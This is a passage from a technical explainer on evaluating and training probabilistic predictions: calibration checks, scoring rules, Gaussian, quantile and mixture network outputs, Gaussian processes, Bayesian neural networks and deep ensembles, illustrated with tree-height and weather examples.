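The simplest check is to measure coverage, the fraction of outcomes that fall inside the prediction intervals. With 100 independent test cases, the measured coverage of a correct 90% interval has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a result of 86% is weak evidence of a problem. With 1,000 cases, the standard error is about 1 point.

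Interval coverage is worth checking at several levels. Gneiting and colleagues tested 5,136 forecasts of wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. The 90% intervals of a standard time-series model contained 90.4% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%. Coverage also doesn't distinguish outcomes above the interval from outcomes below it, so a biased forecast can pass if its intervals are wide enough. Haußmann and colleagues also point out that correct coverage does not show that the model is correct.

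The **probability integral transform** (PIT) checks all levels at once. The PIT of an outcome y is F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to values up to y. For the 24 m tree it is 0.91. If the forecasts are calibrated, the histogram of PIT values should be flat, with a tenth of them between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. A U shape usually means that the distributions are too narrow, a hump means that they are too wide, and a slope means bias. For ensembles, forecasters use the rank histogram, which counts how often the outcome is below all the members, between the lowest two, and so on.

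A PIT histogram can be flat because errors cancel. In the simulation, the histogram was nearly flat for all four forecasters, including Hamill's, whose three students were each wrong every day. In theory, the cumulative distribution of PIT values for Hamill's forecaster differs from that of a calibrated one by at most 0.32 percentage points.

Physicists call the standardised residual (y − μ)/σ a pull. Over many cases, pulls should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A mean of 0.5 shows that outcomes are on average half a stated standard deviation above the predictions, and a standard deviation of 1.5 shows that the stated standard deviations are a third too small. Haußmann and colleagues caution that skewed or heavy-tailed pulls may simply reflect a non-normal predictive distribution.

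Pulls can have the required mean and standard deviation even when the predictive distribution has a completely wrong shape. In the forest with equal numbers of 10 m and 30 m trees, a normal forecast with mean 20 m and standard deviation 10 m produces pulls of exactly −1 and +1, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Checking coverage reveals the error, because the 50% interval (13.3 to 26.7 m) contains no trees and the 80% interval contains all of them.

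For normal forecasts, the average log score is half the sum of the mean squared pull, the mean log variance and a constant. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, interprets the mean squared pull as a calibration term and the mean log variance as a sharpness term. Without the sharpness term, a network could reduce its training loss by predicting ever larger uncertainties.

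The **spread–error ratio** divides the root mean squared error by the typical spread over the whole test set, rather than dividing each error by its own spread. The ratio should be 1, apart from a correction for small ensembles. A perfect five-member ensemble has a ratio of about 1.10 because the mean of five members is noisy. This noise explains only a small part of the 1.55 ratio in the sea-level pressure forecasts.

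Comparing the predicted spread with the actual error can lead to the opposite conclusion from the mean squared pull. Pernot found such conflicts in published predictions of chemical and material properties, and traced them to heavy tails, where a few cases with very large errors or uncertainties dominate the averages. In simulations with correctly calibrated forecasts, heavy tails made the spread look too large compared with the error. The mean squared pull was more reliable, though it also failed when the pulls had very heavy tails.

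A ratio of 1 also does not show that the spread is larger on days when the errors are larger. Rupp, Spaeth and Birner (2026) measure this separately in *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows*, using a slope that relates changes in spread to changes in error.

### When spread and error agree by accident

Weather centres rely heavily on the spread–error comparison and the rank histogram. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability*, argue that both can indicate a perfect ensemble when the ensemble is badly wrong. They show that the expected difference between the mean ensemble variance (corrected for ensemble size) and the mean squared error is:

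−(bias)² + (V_member − V_truth) − 2(C_members − C_truth)

V_member and V_truth are the long-run variances of one ensemble member and of the true weather. C_members is the covariance between two members, and C_truth is the covariance between a member and the truth. In a reliable ensemble, the bias and both differences are zero, so the total is zero. But an unreliable ensemble's total can also be zero if its terms cancel.

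In one simulation with no bias, the variances are V_member = 4 and V_truth = 1, and the covariances are C_members = 3.3 and C_truth = 1.8. The total is (4 − 1) − 2 × (3.3 − 1.8) = 0, and the rank histogram is flat, even though each member swings twice as far from the long-run average as the weather does. When the ensemble predicts a heatwave, the actual temperature is usually close to that of the mildest members, so the ensemble predicts extreme heat too often.

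Dirkson and Buehner found the same pattern in five-day summer forecasts from Canada's operational ensemble of temperature about 750 m above sea level. Over the southeastern United States, the variance of the members was too large, but spread and error agreed once they removed the average bias. The rank histogram was then roughly flat too, although the ensemble still gave too much probability to the hottest 5% of temperatures.

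A wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong repair. Suppose each member again has twice the correct long-run standard deviation, and the correlation is 0.9 both between members and between each member and the truth. Spread is then smaller than error, and the usual response is to add random noise to the members. The better repair is to halve every member's departure from the long-run average, which reduces the spread. For a very large ensemble with normal distributions, the results are:

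| Forecast | Mean ensemble variance | Mean squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.59 |
| With added noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| With halved departures | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

Both repairs make spread and error agree, but only one makes the forecast much better, a difference that shows up in the full CRPS. Forecasters sometimes measure calibration with only one component of the CRPS, but Dirkson and Buehner show that this component can miss the problem.

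They propose checking the mean, the long-run variance and the correlations separately. This would reveal the errors above and show which correction is needed, but it would miss a distribution that has the wrong shape and the right mean, variance and correlations. Their results for the rank histogram also assume normal distributions, and the Canadian example covers one region for two months, so it does not show how common the problem is.

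### Subgroups and extreme outcomes

Intervals can have nearly correct coverage on average but be too wide or too narrow for particular subgroups. Suppose a model reports a standard deviation of 3 m everywhere, but the true standard deviation of its errors is 2 m in plantations and 3.74 m in old mixed forest, and the test set contains equal numbers of trees from each. The mean squared pull is 1. The 95% intervals contain 94% of all trees, but 99.7% in plantations and only 88% in mixed forest. Modellers can check coverage by forest type, region or predicted spread, although no method can guarantee correct coverage for every input without further assumptions.

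One common check of this kind, the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE), sorts cases by predicted spread and compares spread with error in each group. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) compared it with other measures by training deep ensembles on 16 real datasets and ranking the results. Proper scores mostly gave similar rankings, as did most measures based on coverage or groups, but the rankings often differed between the two families. The model for one dataset ranked high on the proper scores but worst on the other family. Wibbeke and colleagues warn that researchers could pick whichever measure makes their method look best.

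Some of this disagreement is expected because a proper score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so it improves on easier datasets. Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only on the same cases. It makes sense to use a proper score to choose between models on one test set, and calibration checks to see whether the chosen model's probabilities can be trusted. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend the ENCE as one of the two most dependable measures, but on their 10 synthetic datasets it tended to rank the models in the opposite order to most other measures, which is a reason not to rely on it alone.

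Grouping cases by outcome, such as scoring a model on only the tallest trees or the worst storms, is a mistake because it can make a worse forecaster appear better. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated outcomes with a long-run standard deviation of 1, a third of whose variance was predictable. A perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, and an "extremist" always forecast 2.5 higher than the perfect forecaster. Over all cases, the mean absolute error was 0.64 for the perfect forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist, but on the largest 5% of outcomes it was 1.35 and 1.16, respectively.

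As with the overly smooth maps of mean height, very large outcomes mostly occur when the unpredictable part is also large. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's mean averages only 0.67, and its 90% interval contains the outcome just 51% of the time.

The public often judges forecasters only after disasters, which makes always predicting disaster a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues cite the case of six Italian scientists convicted of manslaughter in 2012, after an earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

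*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by the forecast instead, for example all the places where a model predicts about 25 m. Giving more weight to high thresholds in the CRPS integral makes the score emphasise extremes. The score remains proper as long as the weights are fixed in advance and do not depend on the outcome.

### Several variables at once

Scoring each variable separately ignores how the variables vary together. Suppose wind speeds at two neighbouring wind farms have a correlation of 0.9, but a forecaster treats them as independent. The forecast for each farm is correct on its own, so its CRPS and PIT histogram are as good as possible. But the forecaster gives a 1% chance that both farms will have winds in their lowest tenth at the same time, when the true chance is about 7%.

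*Casting Light on Dependency Structures in Ensemble Forecasts* (2025) presents a two-dimensional rank histogram for checking such dependence. To rank competing forecasts, one can use the energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery introduced as a generalisation of the CRPS to a vector of outcomes:

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

The double bars denote the ordinary distance between two vectors. The score is strictly proper, but it often changes little when a forecast gets the dependence between variables wrong. In the wind example it averages 0.827 for the correct joint forecast and 0.863 for the independent one, a difference of 4%. If the true correlation were 0.5, the difference would be under 1%, which would be easy to miss with a small test set. Variables in different units need rescaling, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate the score.

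The variogram score looks at differences between pairs of variables:

variogram score = Σ w_ij (|y_i − y_j|^p − E|X_i − X_j|^p)²

The sum runs over pairs, and the user chooses the weights w_ij and the power p, often 0.5. With p = 0.5, the independent forecast's average score is 4.4 times that of the correct one. But adding 10 to the forecast for both farms leaves the score unchanged, because their difference stays the same. The variogram score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and it also misses some patterns that involve three or more variables. Reporting each variable's CRPS as well would expose the shared error of 10.

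## Training a model to predict the spread of outcomes

A modeller can usually make a network predict a distribution instead of one number by changing only its last layer and its loss. The new last layer outputs the numbers that describe the distribution, commonly a mean and a variance, a set of quantiles, or the parameters of a mixture of Gaussians. The new loss is a proper scoring rule, which scores the predicted distribution against the measured outcome.

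### A mean and a variance

For each input x, the network returns a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), a design that Nix and Weigend introduced in 1994. The loss is the log score of a normal distribution without its constant:

loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

The first term penalises a wide distribution and the second penalises errors that are large compared with σ. If the network predicts 20 m for a tree that is 24 m tall, the loss is 1.99 with σ = 3 m, 1.89 with σ = 4 m and 2.01 with σ = 6 m. For a single tree, the σ that minimises the loss equals the size of the error, and for many trees that look alike, it equals the root mean square of their errors. The network can therefore learn the spread from the measured heights alone.

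The predicted distribution is always a symmetric bell curve, so it gives some probability to negative tree heights. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that the learned variance includes all of the remaining error as aleatoric, even if part of it comes from a badly fitted mean.

### When the variance hides a poor fit

In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed that training with the Gaussian loss can fail badly even on a very easy problem. They trained a network on a sine curve of height 0.4 with noise of only 0.01. With squared error, the network fitted the curve as well as possible within 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, part of its fit was still nearly a straight line after 10 million updates, and it predicted a large variance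 there.

This happens because each data point corrects the mean by its error divided by σ². Suppose the typical error is 0.3 in a badly fitted region and 0.01 in a well-fitted one, and σ has adapted to match. The corrections are then 0.3/0.3² = 3.3 and 0.01/0.01² = 100, so the well-fitted points, which need no improvement, have 30 times the influence. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) describes this as a "rich-get-richer" dynamic. Under squared error, the badly fitted points would have 30 times the influence instead.

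Giving points less weight is sensible if they are noisy, but early in training the loss treats noise the same way as a pattern that the network has yet to learn. In one of Seitzer and colleagues' tests, a network had to predict how an object would slide when pushed. It assigned high uncertainty to a fraction of the data and fitted those cases poorly, even though they were the most important ones because they contained the physical interactions.

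Seitzer and colleagues proposed a remedy, β-NLL, which multiplies each point's loss by σ^(2β) and treats this factor as a constant when computing the corrections. With β = 0 the loss is unchanged, and with β = 1 the model learns the mean exactly as it would under squared error. With β = 0.5, which they recommend as a starting point, the correction is the error divided by σ, so both regions in the example have equal influence. On the sliding task, this cut the typical error to a third.

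Other remedies make different trade-offs:

- **Student-t distributions** have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Across 12 standard datasets, Seitzer and colleagues found that a Student-t output matched the best log score on 10, against 5 for β = 0.5, but it matched the best accuracy on only 5, against 7. Plain squared error matched the best accuracy on all 12.
- **Faithful training** gives the mean the same updates as squared error and stops the variance output from changing the layers that the two share. This protects the mean, but the shared layers may then discard information that the variance needs. For example, if steep ground makes heights more scattered without changing their average, a network trained only to predict the average has no reason to keep track of slope.
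- **Natural parameters** replace the two outputs with μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) lists this among several attempts to stabilise training.

Jordahn and colleagues did not see this failure in their experiments on molecular, image and tabular data, provided they trained until the mean stopped improving. They suspect that other researchers stopped too early, when the log score on validation data was best but the mean was still poor. Stopping early can't explain the failure on the sine curve, where training ran 100 times as long as training with squared error needed. Network size may explain more of the disagreement, since Seitzer and colleagues had better results with larger networks, and Jordahn and colleagues used networks large enough to fit every training point.

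Large networks have the opposite problem. Once the network fits every training point exactly, the errors are zero, and the loss keeps falling as σ shrinks towards zero. The predicted distributions are then far too narrow on new data. Jordahn and colleagues found that the variances were often in the right order but on the wrong scale, so multiplying them all by one factor, estimated on held-out data, fixed most of the problem.

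Their own method trains an ordinary network to predict the mean, freezes it, and then fits simple variance outputs to held-out data, using the network's intermediate layers as well as its last one. For one molecular energy, this improved the average log score by 0.48 over the best network that learned mean and variance together. For another energy, 200 held-out molecules were enough to beat the jointly trained networks. β-NLL did better than their method on a dataset of Californian house prices.

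A single training run can also be misleading about how good these networks are. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, trained each kind of network on 50 random training sets of each size, for six regression problems. On three of the five non-synthetic datasets, the CRPS of networks with a variance output became much less stable at certain intermediate training-set sizes. In the worst case, on Seoul bicycle-rental data, a single run had only a 5.9% chance of scoring within 10% of the average. Switching to β-NLL removed much of this instability, which suggests that the Gaussian loss was partly responsible.

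### Choosing a different curve

The same approach works for any distribution whose density has a formula. A log-normal output allows only positive values and has a longer upper tail. A Laplace output has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and its loss is |y − μ|/b + log b, where b is the predicted scale.

*PlantTraitNet* (Sharma, Trost and colleagues, 2025) predicts four plant traits from photographs taken by members of the public, using a distribution chosen for each trait. It uses a Laplace distribution for leaf area, whose values have a long upper tail, and a Gaussian for plant height, leaf nitrogen and specific leaf area (area per unit of mass). For leaf area, R² was nearly the same with Laplace (0.32) as with Gaussian (0.31). Using Laplace for height as well cut the R² for height from 0.19 to 0.10, although heights are also strongly skewed. Sharma and colleagues suggest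 that the Gaussian may suit height because every training batch contained similar numbers of grasses, shrubs and trees.

Sharma and colleagues used the predicted spread to clean their data. The training labels were typical values for each species, so a photograph of a seedling might have the height of a mature tree as its label. Filtering out the most uncertain photographs removed many that showed hands, bare branches or blurred leaves. But predicted spread also rises with height, so this rule alone would have removed too many trees. A later step therefore removed only photographs with both high uncertainty and a large gap between the prediction and the species' typical value. Cleaning raised the R² of the global map from 0.30 to 0.34 for leaf area and left it almost unchanged for height. Sharma and colleagues report these gains in accuracy but not how often outcomes fell inside the predicted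 intervals.

### Quantile outputs

A quantile network has one output for each chosen quantile and trains each with its own pinball loss. The modeller doesn't have to choose a curve for the distribution, and the interval can extend further above the median than below it. However, the outputs don't determine the distribution's shape between neighbouring quantiles or beyond the outermost ones. If the highest output is a 95% quantile of 24 m, the chance of a tree above 25 m is at most 5%, but it could be 4% or 0.01%.

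Predicted quantiles can also cross, with a lower quantile exceeding a higher one. If the network puts the 80% quantile at 24 m and the 85% quantile at 23.5 m, the implied probability of a height between 23.5 and 24 m is −5%. *Uncertainty Quantification for EO Regression Tasks* (Yadav, Nascetti and Ban, 2026) adds a penalty to the loss whenever quantiles cross, which makes crossing rarer but still possible. A modeller can prevent it by having the network predict the lowest quantile and then a non-negative step up to each successive one.

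In *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression*, Schrödter, Pauls and Gieseke (2026) added quantile predictions to an existing tree height model. The original network takes 12 monthly satellite images and a yearly radar composite and returns one height per pixel. They froze all of it except the final output layer, which they retrained to predict the median. They also added a small set of layers beside the output layer that predicts ten more quantiles, from 5% to 95%. The addition increases prediction time by less than 10%.

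The heights for training and testing come from GEDI, a laser instrument on the International Space Station that measures scattered spots about 25 m wide. The position of each spot is uncertain by about 10 m, and the error tends to be the same along a whole track. The training loss therefore lets each track shift by up to one pixel to find the best match.

On about 49,000 test labels, the average absolute error stayed at 1.90 m, so adding the quantiles did not reduce accuracy. The original model's predictions were above the measured height 58% of the time, and the retrained model's median was above it 50% of the time. The nominal 90% intervals contained 88% of the labels and were 6.5 m wide on average. Intervals from an earlier global map by Lang and colleagues, who combined several Gaussian networks, contained only 64% of the labels and were 12.8 m wide on average.

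The earlier map came from a different network and had more than twice the average error, so that comparison doesn't show that quantiles are better than Gaussians. Schrödter and colleagues therefore also trained their own network with Gaussian and log-Gaussian (log-normal) outputs. The quantile figures in this second comparison differ slightly from the main result.

| Output | Average absolute error | 50% interval: coverage, width | 80% interval: coverage, width | 90% interval: coverage, width |
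|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.17 m | 66%, 3.8 m | 88%, 7.2 m | 93%, 9.2 m |
| Log-Gaussian | 2.04 m | 58%, 3.4 m | 86%, 6.6 m | 92%, 8.7 m |
| Quantiles | 1.90 m | 47%, 2.4 m | 76%, 4.7 m | 87%, 6.3 m |

The Gaussian intervals are too wide, especially at the 50% level. This would happen if most errors are small and a few are very large, because the large ones inflate σ. The errors are also lopsided. In the quantile model, the upper end of the 90% interval is typically 2.5 m above the median and the lower end only 0.8 m below it.

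At the 90% level, the Gaussian intervals are 46% wider than the quantile intervals, but they also contain more of the labels. Comparing intervals with similar actual coverage is fairer. The quantile model's 90% intervals contain 87% of labels and are 6.3 m wide. The Gaussian output's 80% intervals contain 88% and are 7.2 m wide, while the log-Gaussian's contain 86% and are 6.6 m wide. So most of the quantile model's advantage in width comes from its actual coverage being closer to the nominal level, and a simple correction on held-out data might give the log-Gaussian much of the same benefit.

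The quantile intervals are slightly too narrow, probably because of the track shifting. Without shifting, the 90% intervals contained 90% of labels at 7.1 m. Training with shifts removes some of the position error from the loss, but the test labels still contain that error.

### Why tall trees seem to be missed

Among trees whose true height was above 30 m, fewer than 70% were below the model's 95% quantile. This shortfall comes from grouping cases by outcome, which leaves out shorter trees that looked the same from above. When Schrödter and colleagues grouped pixels by predicted height instead, the quantiles were well calibrated in every group. Someone who reads 25 m off the map can therefore trust the interval around it, on average, but searching the map for the tallest trees will still miss many of them.

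The 80% intervals are less reliable at forest edges, where they contain 70% of labels, compared with 78% elsewhere. Schrödter and colleagues define an edge by a jump in the predicted heights, so this grouping doesn't depend on the outcome. They suspect that errors in the laser spots' positions cause the lower coverage, since a 10 m shift matters much more at the edge of a forest than in the middle.

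The intervals also describe GEDI's readings, which sometimes differ from the true tree heights. The laser overestimates height on steep slopes, where the intervals widen. In some crop fields, the label was above 30 m but the model's 90% quantile was below 10 m, and the label was probably wrong.

### Gaussian or quantiles?

Yadav and colleagues compared the two outputs on three tasks, using the same base network and a year of satellite images. The building data came from Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland, and the canopy and biomass data from Finland. The quantile version predicted the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles.

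| Task | Typical error, Gaussian | Typical error, quantile | Gaussian: within 1σ (ideal 68%) | Gaussian: within 2σ (ideal 95%) | Quantile: 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building height | 2.56 m | 2.37 m | 68% | 94% | 82% |
| Canopy height | 2.33 m | 2.54 m | 82% | 94% | 79% |
| Biomass per pixel | 30.1 t | 32.7 t | 75% | 96% | 82% |

Quantiles gave the smaller error for buildings, but the Gaussian gave the smaller error for vegetation, whereas Schrödter and colleagues found that quantiles did better for trees. The studies differ in their forests, labels and error measures. Yadav and colleagues report root mean squared error, which favours a mean over a median when outcomes are skewed. Their Finnish heights also came from airborne lasers, which may produce fewer large errors than GEDI.

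The reported coverage of the quantile intervals is higher than the true coverage because Yadav and colleagues counted an outcome as covered if it was within 1 m of the interval, or within 10 tonnes for biomass. They also added several terms to the pinball loss, including one that shrinks the interval most where the median turns out to be accurate. With these terms, the true quantiles may no longer give the lowest loss.

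Both outputs underestimated the highest values, and the intervals did not cover many of the errors above about 37 m of canopy height or 500 tonnes of biomass. Because these results are grouped by true value, some of the shortfall would appear even with perfect distributions. The rest probably has the same causes as on the Atlantic Forest map.

Yadav and colleagues also tested the global map by Lang and colleagues on the Finnish data, where 79% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation. The map's one-standard-deviation intervals were therefore too wide on these data, although its intervals had been much too narrow in the other study. A map's calibration in one region and against one kind of label is weak evidence about its calibration elsewhere.

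### Mixtures of bell curves

Neither a single bell curve nor a few quantiles describes the forest of 10 m and 30 m trees very well. A mixture density network returns K bell curves, each with its own weight α, mean and standard deviation, and all three depend on the input:

p(y | x) = Σ α_k(x) N(y; μ_k(x), σ_k²(x))

The mixture weights are positive and add up to 1, and the loss is −log p(y | x). If each generation of trees has a standard deviation of 2 m, an equally weighted mixture of Gaussians centered at 10 and 30 m has an average loss of 2.81, compared with 3.74 for the best single Gaussian. With enough components, a mixture can approximate almost any smooth shape, including skewed ones.

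Guilhoto and colleagues show that the components can have a physical meaning. They simulated a particle attracted by three fixed bodies and slowed by drag, so that it always ends up at one of them. The network received only the starting position as input and learned one component for each destination. When they added noise to the starting position, the weight was divided among components near the centre, where a small shift changes the destination, and the weights were close to 0 or 1 further out.

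Mixtures need relatively little data when the outcome falls into a few groups. Guilhoto and colleagues compared them with flow matching, which learns to turn random noise into samples of the outcome and can represent far more complicated distributions. In their experiment with a hidden growth parameter, the mixture network trained on 50 examples had an average log score of 86, compared with 691 for flow matching (lower is better). With 10,000 examples, the two scored similarly. The problems tested had few output variables, and the researchers regard large, unstructured outputs as an open challenge for mixtures.

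Training a mixture can fail in several ways. Each component learns from an outcome in proportion to its share of the predicted density there, so a component that starts far from the data learns almost nothing and may stay unused. Two components can settle on the same group of outcomes. In the worst case, one component collapses onto a single training point. As its σ approaches zero, its density at that point grows without limit while the other components cover the remaining data, so the loss keeps falling even though the model is getting worse. Setting a minimum σ prevents this, which Guilhoto and colleagues do by adding a small constant to every σ.

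The number of components seems to matter less, as long as there are enough. On a problem with several possible causes for one observation, Guilhoto and colleagues tried 1 to 16 components with 1,000 training examples. The log score improved up to about 5 components and then levelled off. Most surplus components received almost no weight, and users can drop any whose weight is below about 1%. Duplicate components do little harm to the predictions, but they make it harder to interpret each component as a separate physical outcome.

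### Ignorance about the model

These outputs all describe the scatter of outcomes under one fitted set of parameters, so they omit the epistemic term in the law of total variance. More flexible distributions omit it too, and Guilhoto and colleagues recommend combining mixtures with ensembles or Bayesian methods to capture it.

The omission matters most far from the training data. A network trained in Finland still returns a σ for a forest in Borneo, but both the σ and the mean are extrapolations. Jordahn and colleagues explain why such a σ need not be large. In a classifier, one output determines both the predicted class and the confidence, so a smooth network must have low confidence near the boundary between two classes. Smoothness doesn't limit confidence this way in a network with separate outputs for mean and variance. The σ for Borneo could be 3 m just because the images resemble Finnish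 ones in the features the network learned.

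## Estimating uncertainty about the model itself

Many networks can fit the Finnish trees equally well and still predict different heights in Borneo. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, a modeller has to consider many models that fit the data and measure how much their predictions differ.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process does this with exact formulas and no network. The modeller first chooses a prior, a probability distribution over whole curves before any data arrive. It has a mean m, which can be a constant, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the curve's values at two inputs. A common choice is:

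k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²))

Here s is the typical distance of the curve from its prior mean, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the curve can change.

Suppose there are N measurements y with noise variance σ². Let K be the N × N matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, and k\* the list of kernel values between those inputs and a new input x\*. The curve's value at x\* then has a Gaussian posterior, for which Haußmann and colleagues give the standard formulas (here with a constant prior mean added):

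mean = m + k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k\*

The variance is the prior variance minus the amount that nearby measurements remove. It does not depend on the measured heights, y, so the prediction is equally uncertain whether two neighbouring trees have the same height or very different heights, unless the modeller also uses the heights to choose s, ℓ or σ.

For example, suppose average tree height varies along a valley, with a prior mean of 20 m, s = 5 m, ℓ = 1 km and 3 m of scatter between individual trees. A forester measures a 24 m tree at 0 km and a 28 m tree at 2 km. The average height halfway between them has a covariance of 25e^(−0.5) = 15.16 with the average height at each measured place, and the averages at those two places have a covariance of 25e^(−2) = 3.38 with each other. By symmetry, each measurement gets a weight of 15.16/(25 + 9 + 3.38) =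 0.406. The predicted average height at 1 km is therefore 20 + 0.406 × (4 + 8) = 24.9 m. Its variance is 25 − 2 × 0.406 × 15.16 = 12.7 m², a standard deviation of 3.6 m. For a single new tree there, the scatter adds 9 m² and the standard deviation is 4.7 m. At 10 km the two measurements have almost no influence, so the predicted average is again 20 m with a standard deviation of 5 m.

These results depend heavily on the kernel. With the same two trees, changing only the length scale gives:

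| Length scale | Predicted average at 1 km | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 21.2 m | 4.9 m |
| 1 km | 24.9 m | 3.6 m |
| 3 km | 25.3 m | 2.1 m |

Modellers often choose the length scale that makes the observed data most probable, averaged over the prior. Treating that length scale as exact leaves out the uncertainty about it, much as plug-in intervals omit the uncertainty in a fitted mean.

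The other drawback is the time and memory that the N × N matrix requires. Inverting it takes time proportional to N³, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. Storing it would take about 19 GB for the 49,000 laser labels that Schrödter and colleagues used for testing, and 8 TB for a million labels.

### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network puts a prior on its weights θ, often a Gaussian around zero for each weight. The posterior given data D is proportional to p(D | θ)p(θ), and predictions average over it. That average has no usable formula, so every practical method approximates it.

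Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from the posterior by treating the negative log posterior as a landscape and the current weights as a ball on it. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its motion for several small steps, then accepts or rejects the end point with a probability that corrects for numerical error. The samples follow the true posterior in the long run, but in a finite run the ball may never cross from one valley to another. Each small step also requires a pass through the whole dataset. Faster versions use only part of the data at each step, which introduces some bias.

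Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It picks a simple family of distributions q, usually an independent Gaussian for every weight, and minimises:

KL(q ‖ prior) − (average over q of log p(D | θ))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term penalises moving away from the prior, and the second rewards fitting the data. Each weight now needs a mean and a standard deviation, which doubles the number of parameters, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

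Assuming that weights are independent distorts the spread of predictions. Suppose two weights have a Gaussian posterior with variance 1 each and a correlation of 0.9. The best independent approximation gives each a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. This makes a prediction's standard deviation 3.2 times too small if it depends on the sum of the weights, and 1.4 times too large if it depends on their difference.

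The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the posterior around the weights of an ordinary trained network, using the curvature there to set the covariance. For a million weights, the full covariance matrix would have a trillion entries, so modellers simplify it or apply the method only to the last layer. The Gaussian describes a single peak of the posterior. If the data determine only that θ² = 4, the posterior has peaks at 2 and −2, and the approximation covers only one of them. Missing the other peak does no harm if both give the same predictions, as when two hidden units swap roles, but otherwise the approximation understates the uncertainty.

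Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest method to add because many modellers already use dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, runs the network repeatedly and takes the spread of the results as epistemic uncertainty. Its inventors interpreted this as a form of variational inference, but the dropout rate largely determines the spread. In a model with one input and one weight, a 10% dropout rate gives a standard deviation equal to a third of the mean prediction, regardless of the amount of training data.

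### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2016) proposed a simpler procedure in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. The modeller trains M networks separately from different random initial weights, using a proper scoring rule such as the Gaussian loss. Each network returns a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m², and the ensemble's predictive distribution is the equally weighted mixture of the M Gaussians. The mixture's mean is the average of the μ_m, and its variance is the average of the σ_m², interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty, plus the variance of the μ_m, interpreted as epistemic uncertainty.

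Suppose three members each report a standard deviation of 3 m for two images, and their mean prediction is 20 m for both. For the first image they predict 19, 20 and 21 m, so the variance is 9 + 0.67 = 9.67 m² and the standard deviation is 3.1 m. For the second they predict 14, 20 and 26 m, so the variance is 9 + 24 = 33 m² and the standard deviation is 5.7 m. For the second image, the mixture gives a 23% chance of a tree above 25 m, while a single bell curve with the same mean and variance gives 19%, so the members' separate predictions are worth keeping.

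With so few members, their disagreement gives only a rough estimate of the variance that unlimited members would show. Dividing by M, as above, underestimates that variance on average, by a third when M is 3 and by a tenth when M is 10. Dividing by M − 1 removes this bias but not the noise. If the members' means are normally distributed, the standard error of the resulting estimate is 100% of the true variance with three members, 71% with five and 47% with ten.

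Disagreement between ensemble members also reflects only what differs between them. Members usually share a dataset and an architecture, so their disagreement mainly reflects what Haußmann and colleagues call training variability. For example, if each member just estimates the average height of the same five trees, every training run gives the same answer and the disagreement is zero, even though the average has a standard error of 1.3 m. Giving each member its own random resample of the five trees would produce a typical spread of about 1.2 m.

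Particle physicists in the NNPDF collaboration do something similar when they estimate how a proton's constituents share its momentum. They train each network on a different resampled copy of the data. Repulsive ensembles instead add a penalty to the loss when members make similar predictions. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) suggests using ensembles of different architectures to capture uncertainty about the choice of model family.

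### Whether ensembles are Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative, but others soon argued that ensembles are Bayesian. *A benchmark study on reliable molecular supervised learning via Bayesian learning* (2020) describes one such argument, from Fort and colleagues. Each member lands on a different peak of the posterior, so averaging the members approximates averaging over the posterior. This gives ensembles an advantage over methods that describe only one peak. However, a plain ensemble ignores the spread around each peak and weights every member equally, regardless of how much posterior probability surrounds it.

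Formal results followed, some of them for modified ensembles. Milios, Michiardi and Filippone (2020), in *A Variational View on Bootstrap Ensembles as Bayesian Inference*, perturb both the data and the prior for each member and derive conditions under which every training step moves the ensemble closer to the posterior. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, treat ensembles and variational inference as related ways of optimising over probability distributions. They use this theory to design ensembles with interacting members that provably converge to a well-defined optimum.

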